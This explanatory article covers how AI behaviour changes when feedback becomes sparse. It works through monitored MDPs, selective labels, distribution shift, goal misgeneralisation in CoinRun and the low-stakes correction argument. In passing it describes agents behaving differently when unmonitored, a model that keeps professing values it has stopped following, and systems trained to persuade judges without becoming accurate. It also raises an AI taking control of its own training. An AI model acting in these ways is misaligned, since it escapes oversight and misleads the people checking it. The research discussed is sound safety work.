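# How AI behaviour changes when feedback becomes sparse

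## What it means for feedback to become sparse

In machine learning, feedback is any signal of how good an action or output was. An AI system usually gets a lot of feedback while its developers build and test it, and much less once it is in use. Feedback is sparse when it is available for only a small share of the system's actions, even though the standard for judging all of them is unchanged. This is a problem because developers' confidence in a system comes mostly from the period when they checked it closely, but the system takes most of its actions afterwards.

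During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a system, called parameters, so that its outputs score better. In supervised learning, the score comes from comparing each output with a label, the correct answer or true outcome for that case. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each one. Deployment is the use of the trained system on real tasks. Some deployed systems keep the parameters they had at release, while others go on learning.

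A hypothetical online shop uses an AI assistant to decide 10,000 refund requests a day. During a pilot, staff check every decision against the shop's refund policy. After launch they check 1 in 100, so 9,900 decisions a day go unchecked. The policy is still the same, and a customer who is wrongly refused a refund loses as much money as before.

A shop whose staff have judged 100 cases handled by its AI assistant can use those verdicts to change the assistant or only to check it. If staff only count the errors, the assistant stays the same until someone steps in, however many errors they find. If the shop trains the assistant on the verdicts, the training can correct errors without a separate decision to intervene, but the assistant also learns any mistakes in the verdicts and any bias in which cases staff chose to check. Either way, the shop knows less about how well the assistant works when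 there is less feedback. If it trains on that feedback, the training also has less influence on the assistant's behaviour.

### An objective too costly to evaluate often

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early description of sparse feedback as one of three causes of accidents. The other two are a designer writing down the wrong objective and a system learning badly from poor data. When feedback is sparse, the designer knows the right objective but lacks the resources to evaluate it often, and harm can follow from "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

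"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. When unsure about an item, the robot could ask the staff whether they have lost anything, but they won't answer that question all day. The designer's real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no one can spend hours on every training example. Training therefore relies on proxies that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can do well on that proxy by sweeping the mess under a rug.

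Amodei and colleagues framed the task as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions, sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is judged on all of them. That fraction may be random, or the agent may ask for feedback where it would help most. The simplest approach is to learn only from the experience that comes with a visible reward, which for the refund assistant would mean discarding 99% of each day's experience. They expected this to be very slow, and set the goal of learning almost as quickly as if the agent saw its reward on every episode. As a first trial, they proposed simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes.

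The idea drew on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) credits both works and turns the idea into an algorithm for neural networks. It also changes where the reward is missing, making it available only in some settings, such as a laboratory or wherever a human supervisor is present. A self-driving car, for example, might receive rewards on closed courses but not on public roads. The method first trains an agent where the reward is available, then treats the agent's own successful runs as demonstrations and infers from them a reward to use elsewhere. On control tasks with images as input, this beat both a policy trained only where the reward was available and a reward model fitted directly to the known rewards.

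That success depends on the assumption, which Finn and colleagues state explicitly, that the settings with and without rewards come from the same distribution. A shop that ran its pilot on January's clothing returns and then launched across electronics and travel bookings would have violated that assumption.

### A reward that exists although nobody sees it

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward for each action. For the refund assistant, the state is the request and the customer's record, the action is to approve or refuse, and the reward might be +1 for a decision that follows the policy and −1 for one that breaks it. The standard theory assumes the agent sees every reward.

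Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, dropped that assumption. They placed a second process, the monitor, between the environment and the agent. At each step t the environment generates a reward rₜ, exactly as before. What reaches the agent is the monitor's output, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, for "unobserved". A truthful monitor passes on rₜ or hides it and never alters it. The monitor has states and actions of its own (a camera may be on or off, and the agent may be able to switch it), and it can have its own reward mₜ, for instance a charge for each use. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

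Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (rₜ + mₜ),

where γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum contains the true reward rₜ, whether or not the monitor showed it.

Feedback is sparse when the monitor returns ⊥ on most steps while the rule that generates rₜ stays the same. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The rewards stop, but the supervisor would still give the same ones if present, so the task has not changed. In the shop, the monitor picks 1 decision in 100 at random, and a wrong refusal scores −1 whether or not it is picked.

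A learning algorithm still has to handle ⊥ somehow, and the obvious choices fail. Parisi and colleagues tested several on a grid of nine cells, with a goal worth +1 and, in the harder versions, penalty cells worth −10. The agent lost 0.2 for each step on which it saw the reward. An algorithm that treated ⊥ as zero learned to walk straight across the penalty cells with the monitor off, because it counted the unseen −10 as 0, and to ask for monitoring when a positive reward was near. It learned the same policy with all 100 random seeds. This looks like concealment, but the algorithm has no representation of concealment and was only miscounting unseen rewards as zero.

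An agent that skipped every step that returned ⊥ could find its way only under monitoring. In a version where a button in the grid switched the monitor on and off, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off. The approach that worked in all the grids kept a running average of the rewards seen for each state and action, and used that average whenever the reward was hidden. An agent that has once seen −10 for a cell then counts −10 there with the monitor off as well. This method provably reaches the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, the monitor never shows a false reward, and every reward is visible under at least some conditions. It is slower than learning with rewards always visible, which reached the best policy up to twice as fast when rewards were noisy.

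### Why sparse feedback differs from sparse reward

Sparse feedback is easily confused with sparse reward, an older and better-known problem. In a game that gives a reward only for a win, the rewards over five moves might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The agent sees all five, and each zero correctly shows that the move earned nothing. Under sparse feedback, the record for five refund decisions might be ⊥, ⊥, 1, ⊥, ⊥, where ⊥ marks a reward the agent didn't see, while the actual rewards were 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. The two mistakes are missing from the record.

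The difference matters because remedies for one problem can fail on the other. Many algorithms cope with sparse reward through optimism. They start with a high estimate for anything untried, so the agent tries it, and the reward it sees corrects the estimate. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor where this fails. A small coin lies at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent must press a button, which gives a negative reward, before it can see what either coin is worth. An optimistic agent skips the button to avoid the known loss and takes the near coin. It sees ⊥ instead of the coin's value, so its high estimate for that coin is never corrected. It keeps returning to the near coin and never discovers that the far one is worth more.

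To learn anything, the agent has to take an action that looks bad by its own estimates, just for the information. Once it has learned, the best policy is to fetch the large coin without touching the button, since the coin gives the same reward whether or not the agent sees it. The researchers then changed the corridor so that every empty cell gave a visible penalty that grew with the distance to the large coin. The agent now had plenty of informative feedback but still went to the small coin. A shop assistant that could refer doubtful cases to staff, at a price per referral, would face the same choice.

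Sometimes an agent can do nothing to make a reward visible. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a task hopeless when every policy is optimal under some reward function that fits what the agent can observe. A task whose rewards are never visible is hopeless in this sense, because the agent's experience cannot favour one policy over another. More often, only some of the rewards are permanently hidden, for example because the sensors do not reach a room or nobody supervises in the evening.

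For those in-between tasks, Kazemipour and colleagues use a worst-case rule. After enough attempts to see a reward, the agent assumes that any reward it has never seen is as bad as it could be. In their example, one path leads to gold, one leads to a snake, and one has an outcome the agent can never observe, either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold, which means it may miss the treasure. They proved the first bound on how much experience an agent needs to reach this cautious policy. Earlier results guaranteed success only in the limit of endless trials.

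All of this work used tasks small enough to list every state in a table. Mohammedalamen and Bowling replaced the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Their agent waters plants in a room where only the left half has monitoring. It learned to water correctly in the right half too, although under the tabular theory no algorithm is guaranteed to solve that task. Then they put cacti in the right half, where watering one brings a one-point penalty that the agent never sees. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

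One measure of the failure is the reward model's squared error on unmonitored cases divided by its squared error on monitored ones. This ratio was about 1.004 in the room with only plants and above two billion with cacti. The second figure is less dramatic than it looks because rewards in this task run only from −1 to +1, so most of the ratio must come from a tiny error on monitored cases. This is worrying because the model looked almost perfect when judged by the cases with feedback. A more cautious version, which trained 500 reward models and planned around the more pessimistic ones, cut the watering of unfamiliar plants by up to a factor of five.

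### Random, late and selective gaps

The harm from missing feedback depends on why it is missing. The shop's lottery gives every decision the same 1-in-100 chance of being checked, so the gaps are random. The checked cases differ from the unchecked ones only by chance, and more checks tend to shrink that difference.

Late feedback arrives after a delay, called the feedback latency, between an action and the moment its feedback can correct the system. Suppose the shop learns of a wrong decision only from the customer's bank, 30 days later. The assistant has by then decided another 300,000 requests. If some change on the first day raised its error rate from 2% to 5%, the shop has made 9,000 extra mistakes before it learns of the first one, even if the bank eventually reports every case. Parisi and colleagues allow for rewards that become visible only after a while, or stop after a while, and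 they point out that delayed feedback may never arrive. For example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. If the owner comes home to a wet floor, the robot gets its bad mark late and has to work out which of many actions earned it. If the floor dries before the owner returns, the robot gets no bad mark for the spill.

When feedback is selective, the decision itself determines whether the outcome is observed. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Researchers call these partly observed outcomes selective labels, a term that goes back to 2017 work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*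 (2024) lists further cases from medical testing, hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

Selective gaps can mislead far more than random ones, even when they leave many more labels. Suppose that when the assistant approves a refund, the customer sends the item back and the warehouse sees whether the claim was true. When the assistant refuses, nothing comes back. One day's decisions might look like this:

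| Decision | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Refused | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 560 | 5.6% |

A daily random check of 100 decisions will find between 1 and 10 errors on most days. Each day's result is imprecise, but the results centre on the true error rate of 5.6%, and after 30 days their average will usually be within a percentage point of it. The warehouse supplies 8,000 labels a day, which show an error rate of 2%, and the figure is still 2% after 30 days and 240,000 labels. If the share of refusals that are wrong rises to 40%, the true error rate rises to 9.6%. The random checks will show this increase, but the warehouse figure will stay at 2% because its labels don't cover refusals. If the assistant refused every doubtful request, the warehouse figure would improve.

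Training on such labels can make the assistant worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, put here in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay. Each has one feature, which is −1 for nine in ten applicants and +1 for the rest. The model scores applicants by multiplying this feature by a weight θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum B, and accepts those who score zero or more. With labels for everybody, the best permitted weight is 0, which gives every applicant a score of zero and so accepts them all.

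If the weight instead starts anywhere above 0, the model accepts only the +1 group, all of whom repay. Retraining on those labels makes the model more confident in the same direction and pushes θ to its maximum, B. With B at 5, the model gives the accepted group a 99.3% chance of repaying and the refused group 0.7%, although everyone in the refused group would have repaid and the applicants never changed. Since B can be any size, the retrained model can end up arbitrarily far from the right one. The example is meant to show that no general guarantee exists, so it doesn't estimate the usual damage, and restricting the model to one non-negative weight makes the failure unusually clear-cut. The feedback loop itself requires only that a model's decisions determine which of its mistakes people see.

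Statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in it. This works only if each kind has at least a few labels. If the assistant refuses every request above 500 dollars, those requests have no labels to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) observe in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain every factor that matters. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that disagreement between decision-makers can help, because an applicant whom one loan officer would refuse may reach another who accepts, which produces a label. A single assistant that decides every case the same way removes this disagreement.

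### What thin feedback can hide

Fewer checks do not make a system behave worse unless something else also changes. If the shop's assistant keeps its parameters, meets the same mix of requests and cannot tell which decisions staff will review, its error rate after launch will match the pilot's. The shop will only have a less precise estimate of that rate.

The requests may change, causing distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The assistant's behaviour may also drift, meaning that it gradually departs from what was intended, whether because the world, the context or the model has changed. Or the assistant may be able to tell reviewed decisions from unreviewed ones and treat them differently, in which case its record under review describes only the reviewed decisions. In the shop, all three would first appear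 as a rise in wrong decisions among the 9,900 that nobody checks.

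## Why good behaviour in training does not settle behaviour elsewhere

An error rate from training or testing describes the cases people checked at the time. It can mislead about later cases because the system may encounter more of the cases it always handled badly, or new cases where its training didn't determine its behaviour. Both can happen without any change in the system, and when feedback is sparse, either can continue for a long time before anyone notices.

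### How the situations change

Distribution shift means that the inputs, such as refund requests, or the right answers to them differ between training and use.

Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, which researchers call covariate shift. Some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the correct answer for each stays the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bikes and then given paintings of them. The classifier makes more mistakes on the paintings, even though the correct labels haven't changed.

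In label shift, how often each answer is right changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a shop sells a faulty batch of kettles, and the valid share of kettle claims rises from 20% to 60%. An AI assistant that learned to doubt kettle claims will refuse too many.

Concept shift changes which answer is right for the same input. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then serves a new one. This works only as far as users agree on what counts as spam. If one person reports a newsletter as spam and another reads it every week, the right label for it depends on the user.

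A system can also cause the shift itself. If the shop's assistant tends to approve requests that mention damage in transit, customers will learn to mention it, and it will no longer help distinguish honest claims from dishonest ones. This also happens during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that every update to an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, changes the situations it learns from next.

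Agents also face longer tasks outside training. An agent with an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. Its mistakes may also not be independent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found stronger goal drift in tests with longer phases of a task.

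Agents may also have more options in use than in testing. If the shop's assistant could only recommend refunds during the pilot but can pay them after launch, its pilot record contains no payments to the wrong account because it couldn't make payments at all. Users may also collectively try harder than the evaluators did to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts this as distribution shift and treats rare inputs that trigger severe misbehaviour as a separate problem. An input that occurs once in 100,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but a shop with 10,000 requests a day will receive it about every ten days.

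Agents take on work that people can no longer judge reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which training on feedback made AI systems more persuasive to the people who judged their answers, but no more accurate. In such work, approval rates may be high only because the errors have become harder to see.

### When the average falls but the model stays the same

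Suppose the shop's assistant is right on 95% of short requests and 70% of long ones, and nobody alters it after the pilot. Only the mix of requests changes:

| | Short requests | Long requests | Overall accuracy | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5% | 750 |
| After launch | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% | 2,000 |

The assistant would still answer every request as it did in the pilot. Comparing the old and new models, or searching the new model's parameters for a fault, would reveal nothing.

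If the pilot records include the length of each request, the shop can predict this fall in accuracy without any new labels. Among 1,000 pilot requests, the assistant got 45 short ones and 30 long ones wrong. Long requests are now six times as common, so the shop multiplies the 30 errors by 6. Short requests are 4/9 as common, so it multiplies the 45 errors by 4/9. That gives 180 + 20 = 200 errors per 1,000, which matches the true rate of 20%. Statisticians call this correction for unbalanced samples importance reweighting. It works here because length is the only thing that changed and the records include it. If the new long requests were about travel bookings instead of clothes, the assistant might no longer get 70% of them right.

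### How far a measured error rate carries over

Ben-David and colleagues proved a general limit on how bad the error can become after a shift. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as approving or refusing a refund. Let E(h) be the error rate of a model h on cases like those in training, and E′(h) its error rate in use. Then

E′(h) ≤ E(h) + ½d + λ.

The quantity d measures the distance between the distribution of training inputs and the distribution of inputs in use. Any two models of the same type as h disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of inputs in use, and d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the sum of two error rates, E(g) + E′(g), where g is the single model with the lowest combined error across both settings.

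The proof takes three steps:

1. In use, h is wrong at most as often as g is wrong plus the rate at which h and g disagree.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate in use exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most ½d.
3. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at a rate of at most E(h) + E(g).

Adding these up gives the bound.

Without labels from use, the shop can still work out part of this bound. It knows E(h) from the pilot. It can estimate d from the requests alone, because it can check whether two models disagree without knowing the right answer, although the estimate requires enough requests and a limited class of models. But λ includes an error rate in use, which the shop can't measure without those labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the non-estimable term and finds some version of it in all the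 bounds of this general form.

In the example of short and long requests, E(h) is 7.5%. If two models of the permitted type can disagree on every long request and on no short one, their disagreement rises from 10% to 60%, so ½d is 50 percentage points. The bound is therefore 57.5% plus λ, while the actual error is 20%. The bound is this loose because it must cover the worst case, a model that is wrong on all the requests that became more common.

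Concept shift is harder to detect. Suppose the requests stay the same, but the shop shortens its refund period, which reverses the right answer for 10% of them. E(h) is still 7.5% and d is zero. Any single model must be wrong on each affected request under either the old policy or the new one, so λ is at least 10%. Monitoring only the incoming requests would not reveal this change.

Even a few labels collected in use help. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training that gives weight α to errors on new cases and 1 − α to errors on old ones. This weighted error differs from the error in use by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so a larger α reduces the effect of the unknown term λ. A larger α also makes the model depend more on a small sample, and therefore more on chance.

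### Many rules that fit the same feedback

The bound treats the model as given, but training could often have produced a different model with the same score. Suppose that in the pilot every valid claim came with a photo and no invalid claim did. The rules "approve if the policy allows it" and "approve if there is a photo" would then agree on every request, so no amount of feedback from the pilot could show which rule the model had learned. The rules would disagree if an honest customer later sent a valid claim without a photo.

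In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on new ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

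Average accuracy fell because pixelated images are hard, but the wider spread shows that training had left the models' behaviour on such images partly to chance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which copies would be more accurate on pixelated ones. The researchers also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of copies disagreed on 50.9% of those images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

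D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, if doctors have left ink marks around the skin lesions they judged cancerous, a model that ignores the ink scores lower in training. When training is underspecified, a good rule would score as well as a bad one, but nothing in training ensures that the model learns it.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a much larger spread in small networks of the type used in language models. They trained 278 networks, again with different seeds, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. They then trained each network on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside, while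 the test mixed cities from the two groups.

After the original training, the networks' losses, which measure how badly they predicted the text, were within 5% of one another. But their accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 networks showed no real ability to generalise. On new questions of the kind they had trained on, the typical network was right 89% of the time, and networks that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed. When the researchers supplied each city's true coordinates inside the network in a separate version of the experiment, accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates made no difference. This suggests that a network's score depended on the internal map it happened to form. The task is artificial, but copying internal representations from a strong seed to a weak one also improved generalisation in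 two small language models.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards uses a video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could cope with levels they had never seen. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. In each one, the character starts at the far left and must avoid fatal obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

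Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this game for 200 million time steps, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end and worth 10 points. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward. To find out which of the two the agents had learned to do, the researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

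The agents still avoided enemies and got over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. If the agent got stuck or died instead, that would be a capability failure. "Goal" here means whatever reward function would best explain the behaviour, whether or not the agent represents such a goal internally.

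An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so raw scores can look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun in which a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues had used a similar check, counting how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident.

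The agents' training algorithm has a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and an actor, which chooses the moves. Across 950 game images, the critic gave much higher estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agents pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong goals, roughly "reach the wall" and "move right".

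Similar failures appeared in mazes. In one, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key, though half of them were useless. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than the reward for opening a chest. If so, an agent that is rarely rewarded may be more likely to learn to pursue some frequent event that usually precedes the reward.

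Every reward in CoinRun was correct and the agent saw all of them, so more frequent feedback on the same levels would not have helped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best policies in every training situation. In that case, a large class of training methods may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. The result shows only that this can happen. How often it does depends on which goal is easier to learn with the training method.

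### Ambiguous training in language models

Language models go through several stages of training on different data, so an early stage may determine how a model resolves an ambiguity in a later one. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose crews by a charter of egalitarian rules or pick the cheapest. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air first trained on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another trained on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 worked examples, in which the crew chosen under the charter was always also the most profitable choice.

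The researchers then gave the models voyages on which the two motives conflict. Although both models had been trained on identical demonstrations, the one that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Next, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposing motive. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. But in ordinary conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who checked its values by asking about them would have missed the change. The experiment uses a simple fictional world, and most of the conditions rest on a single training run, so the exact percentages could change.

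Training can also change behaviour that the examples never addressed. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four language models on one value at a time, using values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They measured how far each model's choices moved towards or away from 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity while they applied the values gave the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.45. Developers can therefore foresee some of these side effects, but they still have to test for the rest.

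*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict how game-like agents will behave in unfamiliar environments. It uses more than 100 training pipelines and tests each resulting agent in over 250 such environments. Its premise is that researchers still know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes what an agent ends up pursuing.

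### Whether broader training removes the ambiguity

A natural objection is that CoinRun's designers created the problem by always putting the coin in the same place, and could have fixed it by moving the coin. Good evidence supports this. Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original result, then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level and found that it could cope with coins anywhere. A small share of cases can also settle an ambiguity for the worse. The 164 examples in the trading experiment were decisive, but they pushed the models away from the motive the researchers had first instilled.

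An agent may learn to pursue a proxy instead of the true goal if too few training levels separate the two, and the threshold varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the proportion of these levels. Under standard training, agents pursued the proxy when fewer than about 10% of levels separated the goals in two kinds of maze, and fewer than about 1% in the third. The paper's explanation is that training never finds a perfect policy. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce such an agent.

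Their alternative uses a second algorithm to find levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and trains the agent more on those. The strongest version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero proportion of goal-separating levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. However, that version was given the exact best achievable score for each level. When it had to estimate the score from past attempts, it did worse than standard training in one maze. If no training level separated the goals, the method succeeded only when the second algorithm could create such levels itself. The researchers acknowledge that the method also needs a correct reward on exactly those levels.

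A large training set can still lack the variety that matters. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in layout and difficulty but not in the position of the coin. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image test with larger models that had first trained on 300 million images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose to 86.2%, but the models' accuracy still varied about eight times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Developers can try to cover missing cases by training models on the reasons behind a rule, but Baines and colleagues found that this training carried over inconsistently to rules missing from the worked examples.

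Sparse checks after launch make it harder to find the cases that reveal what an assistant has learned. Suppose the shop's assistant has learned to approve claims that include photos, and 1 request in 100 would reveal this. Staff who check 100 random requests a day will see one such request a day on average, and none on more than a third of days. They may well record those they see as isolated mistakes.

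Broader data helps least where people cannot tell which answer is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that labels code, some of which has faults too subtle for the human evaluator to detect. On code the evaluator can judge, an agent that reports the real faults gets the same marks as one that reports only the faults the evaluator would find. Adding the difficult code to the training set with the evaluator's labels would make matters worse, because the agent that reports the real faults would lose marks for correct answers.

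## How frequent correction limits the damage of change, and when it fails

A developer who cannot foresee every situation can keep correcting a system after its release. If the shop's assistant starts refusing valid kettle claims, staff can mark those refusals as wrong and retrain it on that feedback. The damage in the meantime depends on how much harm each mistake does and how soon the correction arrives. In 2021 Paul Christiano used this idea to argue that distribution shift does little damage as long as the stakes are low.

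### The low-stakes argument

The argument has four premises:

1. No single decision matters much, and neither does any small number of decisions.
2. New data keep arriving, and developers retrain the system on them before the harm adds up.
3. The judge who scores the system's decisions scores them correctly.
4. Training finds the better behaviour when the scores favour it.

Suppose all four hold and the shop starts to sell travel bookings, which its assistant handles badly. Each wrong refund costs a little money. Staff mark the mistakes, the next round of training includes them, and the assistant improves. The errors last only a short time, and the shop never had to predict that travel bookings would cause trouble.

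The same reasoning applies to CoinRun. An agent that has learned to run to the right will start to miss coins once they are placed elsewhere, its rewards will fall, and further training will change its behaviour. Nobody needs to know in advance whether the agent had learned to run to the right or to get the coin.

Christiano did not claim that real deployments meet these conditions. He wanted to split the problem of making AI systems behave as intended into two parts. When stakes are low, the main remaining difficulty is finding a good way to score decisions, while catastrophes need separate treatment.

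### A target for the total loss

The formal version compares the system with an ideal one that behaves as intended at every step. The target is a total loss, relative to that ideal, of order

ρk√T.

T is the number of decisions, and ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can change the total value if the system behaves as intended afterwards. The latency k is the number of decisions by which training lags behind use, so the system that makes decision t + k can have trained on everything up to decision t. "Of order" means the formula leaves out a constant factor.

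With ρ = 1, T = 10,000 and the constant set to 1, the formula gives a loss of 100 at a latency of k = 1 and 3,000 at k = 30. It reaches the worst possible loss, 10,000, at k = 100, so it gives no useful limit for longer latencies. These figures illustrate how the loss scales and are not a forecast, since the real constant could be much larger or smaller.

Because the total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. At k = 1, it is 0.01 over 10,000 decisions and 0.001 over a million. If nobody corrects an assistant and its error rate stays the same, its average loss stays constant however many decisions it makes.

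To derive the bound, Christiano compared two possible futures for each decision t. In the first, the system behaves as intended from decision t onwards. In the second, it makes its actual decision t and behaves as intended only after that. The difference in value between them is the loss from decision t, which is at most ρ. Replacing the intended decisions with the actual ones, one at a time, turns the ideal history into the actual one, so the losses from all T decisions add up to the total loss.

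This is the setting of online learning, where a learner handles cases one at a time and adjusts after each. Researchers measure regret, the gap between the learner's total score and that of the best fixed rule. For many problems, the learner can keep regret to about √T over T cases, whatever order they come in, even if an opponent picks them. A distribution shift is one such order, so the same bound covers it.

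For gradient descent, the standard training method, the proof covers only convex problems, where the error plotted against the parameters forms a single bowl and going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's error doesn't have this shape, so nobody has proved that current AI systems meet the ρk√T bound. Christiano expected neural networks to behave similarly in practice, and judged the experiments so far broadly consistent with that.

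Low regret means doing about as well as a fixed rule, so it is only useful if that rule is usually right. Under concept shift, such as when the shop shortens its refund period, the fixed rule may often be wrong. The shop can avoid this by including the current policy in the assistant's input, so that a single rule can cover the old and new policies.

The formula also assumes that feedback eventually arrives for every decision. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) includes a bound on regret when feedback has random gaps. Take a learner whose regret over T cases is at most R(T) when it sees every answer. If it sees a random sample of q answers on average, its regret is at most (T/q) × R(q). With R(T) = √T and 10,000 decisions, checking 1 in 100 raises the bound tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, before accounting for any delay.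 The proof needs each check to be independent of the case, so it doesn't extend to selective gaps.

### Testing the premises

Some acts cannot be undone. If the assistant deletes the shop's only customer database, retraining can teach it not to do so again but won't bring the records back. For such acts, ρ is so large that the bound is useless. The first premise also excludes any AI system that could quickly take control of its own training, because later corrections would never reach it.

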